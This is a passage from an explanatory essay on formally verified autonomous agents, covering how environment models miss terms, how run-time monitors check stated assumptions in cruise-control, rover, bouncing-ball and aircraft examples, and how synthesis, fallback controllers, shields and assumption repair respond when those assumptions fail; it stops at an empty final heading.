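# Novelty that breaks a verified agent's assumptions and novelty its model has no terms for

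## What a verified agent's model contains and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer doing the search, to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Researchers have applied it to autonomous agents, programs that decide for themselves what to do and when, such as the software in charge of a driverless car, a satellite or a search-and-rescue robot. A proof about such an agent covers the agent together with a model of its surroundings, and the model is always a simplification. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) acknowledge in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that engineers can build increasingly precise models of the real world, but never a perfect one.

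The world can depart from the model in two ways. Something can happen that the model describes but rules out, as when a driver accelerates at a moment when the modellers assumed no driver would. Or an object or event can appear for which the model has no term. Software can often detect the first kind while the agent is running. The second is much harder to detect because the detector also works from a list of terms, usually the same one.

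### Checking an agent against a model of its environment

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The output is yes or no, and a "no" normally comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails. Researchers most often verify agents by model checking, which tests the property on every execution that the system and environment models together allow.

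The environment model is usually an over-approximation, which means it allows every behaviour the real environment can show, and usually more. This kind of error is safe because an agent that behaves well across the larger set also behaves well across the real one. The drawback is that verification can report failures in situations that could never occur. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these false alarms that verification becomes useless.

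Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check the agent's actual code. Their agents consist of a store of beliefs, a set of goals and a set of plans for reaching them. In this literature, a "belief" is any entry in the store, whether or not it is true. Dennis and colleagues verify only this decision-making part, separately from the continuous control that moves the machine. A conventional safety proof establishes □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments", meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Theirs establishes □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", meaning that the agent never believes something bad is happening.

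How closely those two formulas agree depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the weaker one partly on the ground that people judge one another this way, calling a pilot safe if the pilot has weighed all the information available and competently made the safest choice. They divide the job into two analyses, one of whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and one of how reliable those beliefs are, and their own proofs deal with the first. This division is sensible, but much of what can go wrong on a road falls under the second, which they leave to other methods.

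### The cruise-control agent

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, verify an agent that runs a car's cruise control on a simulated motorway. The environment can give it four beliefs:

- `safe`: it is safe to accelerate
- `driver_accelerates`: the human driver is pressing the accelerator
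- `driver_brakes`: the human driver is pressing the brake
- `at_speed_limit`: the car has reached its speed limit

The specification lists two actions, accelerate and brake, but the code also calls a third, for maintaining speed. The agent starts with the goal of reaching the speed limit. It accelerates if it holds the belief `safe`, holds neither of the beliefs about the driver's pedals, and is not already accelerating or at the limit. When it loses the belief `safe`, it brakes. It also brakes if the driver brakes. If the driver accelerates, the agent does too, but only while it holds `safe`.

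The *vocabulary* of a verified system is the set of variables, predicates and events in which its designers write the model, the assumptions and the guarantees. The environment model here needs ten events, because each of the four beliefs can appear or disappear and the agent can take either of two actions. The agent's code adds a few private entries, such as a belief that it is braking. A *trace* is a sequence of events from the vocabulary. Ferrando and colleagues define traces over "a fixed universe of events", and much of what follows depends on that universe being fixed.

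The sensors and software that turn conditions on the road into those ten events make up the *abstraction map*. In the cruise-control system, a Java program reads the simulated speeds of the vehicles, and a component that Ferrando and colleagues call the abstraction engine converts such readings into the presence or absence of each belief. A rule in this software decides when the situation ahead counts as `safe`. The proof about the agent covers only what happens after that rule has run.

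### Sixteen combinations, or fewer

The simplest environment model for this agent places no conditions on the four beliefs. Each time the agent polls its sensors, the model checker generates all 2⁴ = 16 subsets of the four, and any subset can follow any other. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting from a model like this because the result then holds for the agent "no matter what information it receives". However, each additional belief doubles the number of subsets.

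So Ferrando and colleagues restrict the model, using two constraints written in a small language that they designed for the purpose:

- when the car believes `driver_accelerates`, it believes `safe`
- the car believes `driver_accelerates` before believing `at_speed_limit`

The `safe` constraint removes the four subsets that contain `driver_accelerates` without `safe`, leaving twelve. The speed-limit constraint applies to histories and prevents `at_speed_limit` from appearing until `driver_accelerates` has appeared at least once. Together, the two constraints reduced the number of states the checker had to explore from 7,378 to 2,947.

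Each constraint is an *assumption*, meaning a condition on the environment, written in the vocabulary, under which the proof holds. The property that the checker establishes on that condition is the *guarantee*. For the cruise-control agent it is

□(B `safe` → □◇(B `safe` ∨ B `braking`))

where ◇ means "at some future moment". In words: once the car has believed that it is safe, there will always come another moment at which it either believes that it is safe or believes that it is braking. The opening condition is there because only the loss of `safe` triggers braking for an unsafe road, so a car that never held the belief might never brake. It is a modest promise. "Some future moment" has no deadline, and both halves of the "or" concern the contents of the agent's store.

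In an *assume-guarantee contract*, the system meets a guarantee G if the environment meets an assumption A. If the environment does not meet A, nothing is guaranteed. That is why Ferrando and colleagues generate a *monitor* from the same constraints, a program that reads the running system's events and reports when they break a given condition. The monitor detects the traces that the checker skipped because they were assumed not to happen.

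### Two kinds of novelty

Suppose a driver accelerates when the gap ahead is too short. The abstraction engine publishes `driver_accelerates` while `safe` is absent. This is a *broken assumption* because the vocabulary can express what happened, and the trace violates a written constraint.

Ordinary driving can break these assumptions. The `safe` constraint requires the belief to persist for as long as `driver_accelerates` does, so a driver who is already accelerating when a lorry pulls in ahead breaks it without doing anything new. The speed-limit constraint looks even weaker. Ferrando and colleagues explain it as the idea that a car must have accelerated to reach the limit, but the constraint they wrote refers to the driver accelerating, and the agent is meant to accelerate the car by itself. As written, the assumption fails on any journey where the agent brings the car up to the limit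 before the driver has touched the accelerator.

Now suppose a tyre bursts. None of the ten events describes a tyre. `safe` may disappear as the gap ahead closes, and the agent brakes and records that it is braking, but the car does not slow as it should. Every constraint holds, and so does the guarantee, because the agent does believe that it is braking. The burst tyre is a *missing term*, an object or event that the vocabulary cannot express.

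Whether something counts as a missing term depends on the model and has little to do with how surprising it is. Rain is unsurprising, but the cruise-control vocabulary has no term for it. The driver-assistance model in Damm and Finkbeiner's *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* does have a term for a burst tyre, a variable for tyre damage that marks the rare case in which braking fails to keep the car safe. A model's perimeter, in their usage, is the finite set of environment variables that it restricts.

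Damm and Finkbeiner also show that a missing term need not make a model wrong. Their simple model leaves out lanes, so after a warning about an obstacle, a car that does not brake may end up safe or unsafe. Their refined model adds the lanes of the car and the obstacle and raises the warning only if the two match, so not braking then always ends badly. The simple model is vague but not wrong, because it formally lets every variable outside the perimeter take any value and so already allows whatever the lanes might bring about. However, it cannot show that braking on a warning is the better strategy. If the modellers had assumed that the car always escapes the obstacle, leaving out the lanes would have made the model false.

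Coarse terms help in a similar way. The cruise-control vocabulary has no term for a deer on the motorway. If the abstraction engine withdraws `safe` for any solid object ahead, the agent treats the road as unsafe and brakes, which is all the proof requires. If the engine computes `safe` only from the positions and speeds of vehicles, the deer has no effect on the trace.

### Three things a modeller may not know

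Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, sorts uncertainty about an environment by what the modeller doesn't know. When the parameters are uncertain, the modeller knows the variables and the equations that govern them, but not the numbers in the equations. When the dynamics are uncertain, the modeller knows the variables but not how they change. When the variables are uncertain, the modeller lacks a complete list of the agents and variables.

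Seshia's example is an automated car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a line of five slower cars, A to E, in the lane to its right. Any of them may pull out. Seshia works out the conditions under which the automated car can avoid a collision by braking. A must drift sideways at less than 1 metre per second and B at less than 0.5, while C, D and E can move in any way because they are beyond the braking distance. Nobody knows how A will move, so this is uncertainty about dynamics. But A's sideways speed is a variable in the model, and the car can measure it. If A swerves at 1.5 metres per second, it breaks a stated assumption.

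The same is true of parameters if the modeller treats them as unknowns. For example, the modeller can assume that a braking distance, which depends on the road surface, stays within a certain range, and a value outside that range breaks the assumption. Seshia considers parameters fairly tractable because engineers have established methods for estimating them, and considers uncertainty about dynamics and variables hard. But the modeller has a name for whatever varies in both parameters and dynamics, so only uncertainty about variables produces missing terms.

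Earlier successes of formal verification hardly faced this problem. The environment can influence a device driver only through an interface that someone designed. Nobody designed the interface between a car and a city, and Seshia doubts that anyone can precisely define all its variables.

### Where unstated assumptions hide

If the proof is sound, the guarantee holds on every trace that the vocabulary can express and that satisfies all the assumptions. So when a verified agent violates its guarantee on a trace recorded in that vocabulary, at least one written assumption has failed, and in principle someone can identify it.

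Given this strong result, if a verified car crashes even though every written assumption held, the fault must lie in the difference between the trace and the road, not in the trace itself. The remaining possible sources are the abstraction map and the choice of terms.

The abstraction map depends on the assumption that the agent holds `safe` only when the road really is safe. Nobody can add this assumption to the cruise-control specification, because the specification has only the predicate that the software publishes and none for whether the road is actually safe. Seshia makes the same assumption explicit. He distinguishes the requirement that people actually want, which concerns the real state of the environment, from a substitute that uses only the system's own state, sensor inputs and outputs. He requires that, in every environment consistent with a model of the sensors, meeting the substitute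 implies meeting the real requirement. In his motorway example, the real requirement is to stay clear of every object, and the substitute is to stay clear, for a short time window, of every object that the sensors detect. The two coincide because he assumes that the car's laser scanner covers the whole scene and measures perfectly. A monitor that reads only the scanner's output cannot test that assumption.

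Assumptions hidden in the choice of terms are harder to notice. In the same example, Seshia takes the braking distance to be 40 metres, from a typical range of 24 to 48 depending on the road surface. The derivation uses this figure, but it does not appear in the monitor's condition, which covers only the sideways speeds of A and B. On a slippery surface, both speeds can stay within their limits even though the reasoning that made those limits sufficient no longer applies. The modeller could have included a term for road surface but used a constant instead. This is ordinary practice and harmless in an illustration, but in a deployed car it would be an assumption that no one had written down.

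Dennis and colleagues warn that an executable model can contain assumptions that neither its users nor its modellers notice. Their remedy is to try every combination of perceptions and state any further hypotheses openly. This removes hidden assumptions about which perceptions occur together and in what order, but not assumptions about which perceptions are possible, because the method takes the list of perceptions from the agent's own program. The sixteen combinations cover everything that could happen to the agent's four beliefs, but not events that those beliefs cannot represent.

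Logicians call part of this habit the closed-world assumption: whatever a system does not know to be true counts as false. If an airline's database lists no flight between two cities, the system concludes that there is none. People often use the term loosely to include a second idea, that only things with names exist. Reiter's *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory* treats this idea separately and calls it domain closure. The cruise-control agent relies on both. Its plans treat `driver_brakes` as false when it is not in the store, so the agent cannot distinguish a failed pedal sensor from a driver who is not braking, and it may accelerate in either case. The same rule errs on the cautious side with `safe`, because the car does not speed up unless `safe` is in the store. Domain closure does not provide this protection, because things without names are absent from the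 store whether or not they are harmless.

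## Detecting at run time that a stated assumption has failed

A written assumption has one advantage over a hidden one, which is that a monitor can check it while the agent runs.

### One specification, two programs

Ferrando and colleagues write the cruise-control agent's four beliefs, two actions and two constraints once, in a short text file. A compiler turns the file into a *trace expression*, a formula that describes a set of event sequences, and software generates two programs from it. One is a Java program that stands in for the road during the proof and supplies only the combinations of beliefs that the constraints permit. The other is the monitor, which is written in the logic programming language Prolog and runs alongside the finished agent. It is notified whenever the abstraction engine publishes or withdraws a belief and whenever the agent acts.

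At any moment the monitor is in one state, which fixes the events that may come next. When an event arrives, the monitor takes the transition that matches it. If no transition matches, the monitor reports an error. For the constraint that the car believes `driver_accelerates` only while it believes `safe`, three states are enough:

| Current state | `safe` appears | `safe` disappears | `driver_accelerates` appears | `driver_accelerates` disappears |
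|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither belief held | go to "only `safe`" | stay | **error** | stay |
| Only `safe` held | stay | go to "neither" | go to "both" | stay |
| Both beliefs held | stay | **error** | stay | go to "only `safe`" |

Suppose the road ahead is clear and the driver presses the accelerator. `safe` appears, then `driver_accelerates`, and the monitor moves from the top row to the bottom one. Then a lorry pulls in, the abstraction engine withdraws `safe`, and the monitor has no legal transition. There is also no legal transition if the driver presses the pedal while the monitor is still in the top row. The speed-limit constraint needs only two states, one for before `driver_accelerates` first appears and one for after.

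Because the environment model and the monitor are generated from the same trace expression, a modeller cannot add an assumption to the proof and forget to monitor it. But the two do not match exactly. The environment model supplies whole sets of beliefs, so `driver_accelerates` and `safe` can both disappear in one step, while the monitor reads events one at a time. If a driver lifts off the pedal just as the gap closes, the monitor accepts the change if the withdrawal of `driver_accelerates` arrives first, but reports an error if the withdrawal of `safe` does. Ferrando and colleagues leave to future work an argument, ideally a proof, that the generated environment model behaves as the trace expression specifies.

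### A verified agent that crashed

The constraints cut the time needed to check the cruise-control property from 12 minutes 7 seconds to 4 minutes 33 seconds. For the original agent, this was their only effect, because the property also holds without them. So if a driver breaks a constraint, the monitor reports an error even though the guarantee still holds.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent so that its proof depended on an assumption. Following the principle that an automated car should not override its driver, the new agent lets the driver accelerate in unsafe conditions and does not brake while the driver is doing so. Without constraints, the new agent does not satisfy the property, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. The constraints exclude such a driver from the model, so the agent passed verification, but a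 driver in the simulator could still crash the car by accelerating in unsafe conditions.

The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. The error message included the event, the publication of `driver_accelerates`, and the monitor's current state, which corresponds to the top row of the table. The monitor took about half a millisecond on average to process an event. As the trace grew to 500 events, this time did not increase and memory use barely changed, because these trace expressions never grow as they process events, so the work per event has a fixed upper limit. The monitor only reports the error, and deciding what the car should do next is a separate problem.

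### The rover's mast

In the second case study, the agent controls a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover as it patrols four waypoints, *a* to *d*, on Mars. The specification lists eight beliefs and three kinds of action. The property to be proved is that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling waypoint *a* with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling waypoint *b* with its mast closed and its arm open. The model checker ran out of memory and crashed without constraints, but with nine constraints it proved the property in 51 seconds, after exploring 10,438 states.

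Four of the nine constraints link an action to a belief. Under one of them, the command to open the mast causes the rover to believe that the mast is open. This amounts to assuming that the mechanism never fails, and Ferrando and colleagues broke that assumption by making the simulated mast fail.

After the command to open the mast, the monitor was in a state where the only legal event was the arrival of the belief that the mast was open. The belief never arrived, and the monitor reported nothing until the rover issued its next command, to turn right by 45 degrees. It then reported the turn as the violation, although there was nothing wrong with the turn itself. A monitor that reacts only to events cannot report that something has failed to happen until something else happens. If the agent had planned to wait for the mast before doing anything else, this constraint might never have produced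 an alarm.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof about motion

Beliefs that appear and disappear describe a moving machine only coarsely. A *hybrid system* is a finer model that combines discrete decisions, such as applying the brakes, with continuous motion described by differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can prove that every run of such a model stays safe, but the proof is still about the model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that renaming a proved file from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` does not make a car safer.

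A proof about a model cannot show that the real machine behaves as the model does, so ModelPlex, a method available in KeYmaera X, checks this with measurements. It tests whether any run of the model leads from the variables' measured values at one moment to their values at the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that if the test succeeds and the old state met the proof's assumptions, the new state meets the guarantee. Searching through possible runs while a machine is moving would be slow, so the theorem prover reduces the test to an arithmetic formula beforehand, leaving only that formula to evaluate at run time.

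Platzer uses a bouncing ball at height x with upward velocity v to illustrate this. In the air, gravity reduces v at the rate g. When the ball reaches the ground, its velocity changes from v to −cv, where c is a damping coefficient between 0 and 1. The guarantee is that a ball released at rest from height H always stays between 0 and H. To keep the formulas short, Platzer assumes that c = 1, so the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

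ModelPlex produces two monitors from this proof. The controller monitor checks the discrete step, which in this model is the bounce. With v⁺ and x⁺ for the new values, it requires

((x = 0 ∧ v⁺ = −v) ∨ (x > 0 ∧ v⁺ = v)) ∧ x⁺ = x

In words, the velocity flips if the ball is on the ground and otherwise stays the same, and the height does not change during the step. The model monitor checks the motion as well. Its main condition is

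2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

This is conservation of energy, so any height the ball loses must be matched by a gain in speed. Other conditions rule out heights below the ground and changes of velocity in the wrong direction.

A real ball can break both. If g is 10 metres per second squared and H is 5 metres, the model's ball lands at 10 metres per second and leaves the ground at 10. A real ball might leave at 8, which the controller monitor rejects immediately. The model monitor can compare the moment of release with the moment just after the bounce. The left side is 2 × 10 × (0 − 5) = −100 and the right side is 0 − 8² = −64, so it also reports a violation.

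The alarm is correct, because c = 1 is false for real balls. But the ball will not rise above H, because it loses speed at each bounce and so rises less each time. The controller monitor is more useful in a car. It sits between the controller and the actuators, such as the motors and brakes, and can stop a command that the verified model would not have allowed. This works even for an unverified controller, including one that uses machine learning.

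These formulas assume exact real numbers, which computers cannot handle at any useful speed. A companion tool, VeriPhy, therefore translates the monitors into machine code, with a chain of proofs that the translation preserves safety.

### Assumptions stronger than the guarantee needs

The bouncing ball and the original cruise-control agent rest on stronger assumptions than their guarantees need, so their monitors can report violations that do no harm. Ferrando and colleagues consider it a significant problem to tell acceptable violations from dangerous ones, and they do not solve it.

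One response is to compute the assumption from the component instead of writing it by hand. The *weakest assumption* over a chosen set of interface events permits exactly those sequences of the events under which the guarantee holds. Software can compute it for a component with finitely many states when the guarantee is that some bad event never happens. The software explores the component and marks the states in which the bad event has occurred. It then works backwards, marking every state from which the component could reach a marked one by internal steps that the environment cannot prevent. The assumption forbids any sequence of interface events that could lead to a marked state. The result is a finite state machine that can serve directly as a monitor.

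Such a monitor raises an alarm only when the component's model can go wrong. But if the chosen set of events omits one that the component responds to, the procedure has to allow for that event at any moment, so it forbids more sequences of the remaining events. The procedure also works only from the component's model, so it cannot protect against an influence that the model leaves out.

### Monitoring through imperfect sensors

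The energy condition for the ball requires exact equality, and no sensor is that accurate. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors whose error never exceeds a known bound Δ. The monitor cannot read the true value, so it tests whether at least one value within Δ of each reading would fit the model.

The running example is an aircraft that must avoid another aircraft. In the model, the other aircraft's speed is constant but not precisely known. If each speed reading is off by at most Δ, two readings of a constant speed can differ by at most 2Δ. The simplest monitor therefore compares each reading with the previous one and reports an error if they differ by more than 2Δ.

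A slow change can pass this test. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the readings are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Consecutive readings differ by 0.15, which is less than 2Δ, so the monitor raises no alarm. But no constant speed lies within 0.1 of both 0.5 and 0.8, so the other aircraft must have accelerated, which the model rules out. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n steps the true value can differ from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1) without an alarm.

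They solve this by carrying a range of possible speeds forward from one reading to the next. After the reading of 0.5, the true speed must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The reading of 0.65 narrows this to between 0.55 and 0.6. The reading of 0.8 would require a speed of at least 0.7, so no possible value remains and the monitor reports the drift. The monitor needs to store only the two ends of the range, not the history of readings.

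### What the program reads and what the environment sent

Other software may also alter a monitor's input before the monitor receives it. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studies monitors placed inside a component's own code. It starts from a stronger kind of contract, in which the component must also raise an alarm if the environment breaks the assumption A. However, the component's code receives its data through an input library, which may discard the details that A concerns.

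Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the length of a journey from GPS data. Its contract requires each line of input to hold one point, given as a timestamp, a latitude between −90 and 90, and a longitude between −180 and 180. Timestamps must never decrease. One version of the program reads the numbers one after another and skips line breaks. The other reads a whole line and uses the first three numbers on it. The same monitor is used for both versions and checks the latitude and longitude ranges and the order of the timestamps.

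Suppose an upgraded sensor adds an altitude to each line. The version that reads number by number takes the altitude for the next timestamp and the next timestamp for a latitude. These values soon break the monitor's rules and set off a stream of alarms. The version that reads line by line never uses the fourth number, so it calculates the right distance and needs no alarm.

Now suppose instead that the line breaks disappear. Reading number by number still works, but the line-by-line version reads all the data as one long line, uses the first point and discards the rest. The distance is wrong, but the monitor reports nothing because all the values the program used are in range.

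Before deployment, Sokolsky and colleagues check that the monitor accepts every input that the contract allows, which rules out false alarms. But the monitor also accepts some inputs that the contract forbids, as the missing line breaks show. The researchers suggest comparing the contract's state machine with the monitor's to identify all such inputs in advance. They think it is harder to decide which of these inputs would do harm. In this case, ending the data with a count of the points would let the monitor check that none had gone missing.

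### When a monitor can check an assumption

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some properties can be verified but not monitored. A monitor is useful only if a finite trace can refute the assumption, the monitor can read the variables involved, the readings are true, and the alarm leaves time to act.

A monitor can detect that an assumption has failed only if a finite recording of events can prove it false. This excludes assumptions that something will eventually happen, such as that a driver who accelerates in unsafe conditions will eventually stop accelerating. However long the driver has kept a foot on the pedal, they might lift it the next moment, so no recording of the journey so far can prove the assumption false. Ferrando and colleagues explain that the right verdict on such a condition is "inconclusive", and some logics for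 run-time checking include this as a third value beside true and false. Logicians call a condition that a finite recording can refute a *safety* property, and a condition that something eventually happens a *liveness* property. The cruise-control guarantee is a liveness property, so a monitor could never catch the agent breaking it.

This also explains why a stronger assumption can be better to write down. The modified cruise-control agent fails if the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions forever. If that is the only way it can fail, its weakest assumption is that the driver eventually stops accelerating in those conditions, which no monitor can check. Assuming that the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions forbids far more than necessary, but a monitor can detect a violation from a single event. Another option is a deadline, such as "the driver stops within ten seconds", but the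 vocabulary then needs a clock.

The vanished line breaks are an example of a variable that the monitor cannot read. Some unread variables leave indirect evidence. When a car's wheels slip, its true acceleration differs from the acceleration that the controller commanded, and there may be no sensor that measures the difference. Mitsch and Platzer note that a controller can estimate this difference afterwards from the change in speed. Their monitor accepts the new speed if some permitted amount of disturbance would explain it, which in effect checks that the slip has stayed within bounds.

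It is much harder to check from inside the system whether the readings are true. Mitsch and Platzer assume sensors that are never faulty, so the error always stays within Δ. If the sensor for the other aircraft's speed stuck at 0.5, both of their monitors would stay silent while that aircraft accelerated, because their model predicts a constant speed. They leave such faults to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors and can correct one that disagrees with the others. Machine learning can also introduce errors. If an image classifier misses a lorry, the abstraction engine keeps publishing `safe`, the driver accelerates, and every event in the trace is legal. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats checking the abstraction map as part of the verification.

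An alarm can also be correct but come too late. In ordinary software, a monitor can watch the critical property itself and stop the program when that property fails. With a moving machine, in Mitsch and Platzer's words, there is "no way of reverting time and trying something else". Their example is a rule that a car must stay at least one foot from other cars. For a car that needs 40 metres to stop, as in Seshia's motorway example, an alarm at one foot comes almost 40 metres too late. ModelPlex therefore monitors a stricter condition, derived from the proof, that requires the car to keep a stopping distance that depends on its speed.

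How early an alarm can come also depends on what went wrong. The monitor can catch a bad command before it reaches the brakes or the motor, but it can detect a departure from the assumed environment only through its effects. In the cruise-control simulation, the monitor's half-millisecond delay mattered little, since a car at 20 metres per second covers one centimetre in that time. But the assumption failed only when the driver accelerated with the road already unsafe, so the time left depended on how short the gap was by then.

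### Estimating a risk instead of checking a condition

When sensors are noisy and other vehicles behave unpredictably, a yes-or-no verdict may be the wrong output. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) build a monitor that outputs the probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps. The system raises an alarm if the probability passes a chosen threshold. In one of their examples, an autonomous plane is coming in to land while vehicles cross the runway, and its cameras locate them only imprecisely.

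Their monitor uses a *hidden Markov model*, in which a system moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities and the observer receives only noisy signals that depend on the current state. From a sequence of signals, the monitor calculates how likely each state is and how likely a violation is from that state. Skurka and colleagues estimate the probabilities from simulation runs, which contain very few samples of rare situations. They therefore replace each transition probability with an interval, and the monitor reports the highest risk that values within the intervals could produce. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the reported risk is never lower than that of an *ideal monitor*, the best possible estimator working from the same signals.

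In a test with two robots, one tracking the other, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces. The version with probability intervals almost always overestimated it, which is the safer mistake. In a larger version of the same test, an estimate took 20 milliseconds with intervals and 1.8 milliseconds without. The method did not finish within 12 hours on the largest runway model, and on the next largest, every learned monitor, including its own, gave results far from the ideal.

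Skurka and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the intervals converge to the true probabilities and the monitor converges to the ideal one. The theorem requires the model to have the same states as the real system, but designers choose those states from the variables they consider relevant. To test what happens when this requirement fails, Skurka and colleagues hid some variables from the learning program. On a toy benchmark based on snakes and ladders, the monitor with hidden variables underestimated the risk on a significant number of traces, though less often than the single-probability version. Learning stops when the range between the lowest and highest risk estimates is narrow enough. A narrow range means that the program has plenty of data about the states in its model, but the stopping test does not check whether the model is missing any.

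## What the proof still promises after an assumption fails

When a monitor reports a broken assumption, the proof behind the agent stops applying. The contract has the form A → G, which is true whenever A is false. Once a driver in the modified cruise-control system accelerates in unsafe conditions, A is false for that whole journey, so the car meets its contract whether it brakes or crashes. G may still hold, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

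### A controller that wins by breaking the assumption

This gap is more dangerous when software writes the controller. In *reactive synthesis*, an engineer supplies A and G, and an algorithm searches for a controller that makes A → G true whatever the environment does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the algorithm rejects only the outcome in which A holds and G does not, and treats all others as equally acceptable.

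In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment sends requests and the controller issues grants. G requires the controller to grant every request at the next step. A assumes that requests keep coming forever and that, after each request, the environment sends no more until it receives a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment can either send another, which breaks the second assumption, or wait forever for a grant, which breaks the first. Either way A is false, so the implication is true. They compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

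A controller can use the same freedom when the environment breaks A on its own. Suppose a flight control system must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a synthesised controller may stop serving any of them.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, exclude the first kind of cheating by definition. They accept a condition as an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. The rule about requests fails this test, because the agent can always make it false by withholding grants. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, allow assumptions that the controller could break. They suppose the environment will meet A unless the controller prevents it, and compute a strategy that ensures both A and G.

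Neither approach helps if the environment breaks A by itself. The rover's assumption is that a command to open the mast leads to the belief that the mast is open. This assumption passes the test of Aminof and colleagues because the environment could always supply that belief, but the simulated mast still failed.

### Switching to a fallback controller in time

One way to recover a promise is to hand control to a simpler verified controller when the alarm sounds. Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about when such a *fallback controller* preserves safety. Both rely on the proof's *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and remains true at every step of the model. For a train that must stop before a point e, a suitable invariant is

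x + v²/2B ≤ e

where x is the train's position, v its speed and B its braking rate. In words, the train always has enough track left to stop.

If the alarm concerns the controller's own command, the fallback replaces "accelerate" with "brake" before the train responds, so the invariant still holds.

If the alarm concerns the environment, the physical effects have already begun. The theorem then guarantees the invariant only if the fallback takes over from the last state that agreed with the model and the motion follows the model again from there. A real fallback starts from a later state, so it needs a margin.

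Suppose the train is travelling at 40 metres per second and the model's braking rate is 1 metre per second squared. The invariant then requires 800 metres of clear track. If wet rails reduce the real rate to 0.8, the train needs 1,000 metres. A train that begins braking with exactly 800 metres left passes the stopping point at about 18 metres per second. The monitor can detect the weak braking at once, but the fallback is to brake, which the train is already doing as hard as it can.

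Engineers use the same arrangement to constrain controllers that learn by trial and error. A *shield* checks each action the learner proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, explain that software can compute a shield from a safety requirement and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. Their survey includes a method by Fulton and Platzer that allows for errors in this model. The learner must choose verified actions until the environment visibly departs from the proof's assumptions, after which it may also choose others. Restricting it to verified actions would no longer guarantee safety, because an action proved safe under a false model may be unsafe. The method can also steer the learner back towards states that the model covers, which makes unsafe behaviour less likely but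 does not rule it out.

### Bounding the damage

A designer can also specify a guarantee that weakens gradually as the environment violates the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with two requests that are assumed never to arrive together. The controller must grant each request immediately but never issue two grants at once, so if both requests arrive together, it cannot grant one of them in time. The plain implication from assumptions to guarantees would then let it ignore every later request as well, whereas a sensible controller would drop one request and keep granting later ones.

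*Robust synthesis* turns this into a requirement. The algorithm counts the steps at which the environment violates A and the steps at which the system violates G, and looks for a controller that minimizes the ratio of system violations to environment violations. In the example, each double request needs to cause only one failed step. This restores a guarantee for the designer, one that covers traces on which A is false.

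Counting violations does not work for liveness properties, because no single step can violate them. Existing methods therefore let the system tolerate violations of safety assumptions but require liveness assumptions to hold throughout.

A stricter version preserves G completely. A controller is *k-resilient* if it meets G whenever the environment violates the safety assumptions at most k times between quiet periods long enough for the system to recover. Ehlers and Topcu devised a way to synthesise such controllers. When tolerating violations of one assumption makes it impossible to tolerate violations of another, their method shows the designer the best available trade-offs.

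However, "at most k violations between quiet periods" is itself an assumption about the environment. It's weaker than the original, but if the environment breaks it, the implication again has a false premise and guarantees nothing. A permanently jammed mast fails every time the rover tries to open it, so no value of k is large enough.

### Rewriting the assumption

If the environment has changed permanently, the designer can weaken the assumption A to allow what happened, then check whether any controller can still ensure the guarantee G. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) automates this for specifications in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic for which synthesis is comparatively fast.

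Their introductory example is a controller that shares a communication channel between two devices. It must eventually grant each device's request, never grant both at once, and grant nothing while a third party has locked the channel. The assumption is that the channel is never locked, written □a, where a means "unlocked". It fails when someone locks the channel.

An earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues repaired this specification by deleting both the assumption and the rule against granting access while the channel is locked. The resulting controller could ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues propose two repairs that keep every guarantee:

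- □◇a: the channel may be locked, but it always becomes unlocked again.
- □((g1 ∨ g2) → a): the channel is unlocked whenever either device has a grant (g1 or g2).

Both repairs have drawbacks. Under □◇a, the controller can meet its guarantees by waiting, but no monitor can check □◇a because it is a liveness property. A monitor can check the other repair, but whether that repair works depends on whether the environment or the controller moves first. Suppose that at each step the environment sets the lock before the controller chooses its grants, and it locks the channel forever while a request is waiting. The controller can then make the implication true only by granting access anyway, which breaks the new assumption and the locking rule at the same time. The controller did the same thing in the earlier example by withholding every grant.

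In their five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found weaker assumptions that allowed them to keep all the original guarantees.

### A robot that repairs its own task

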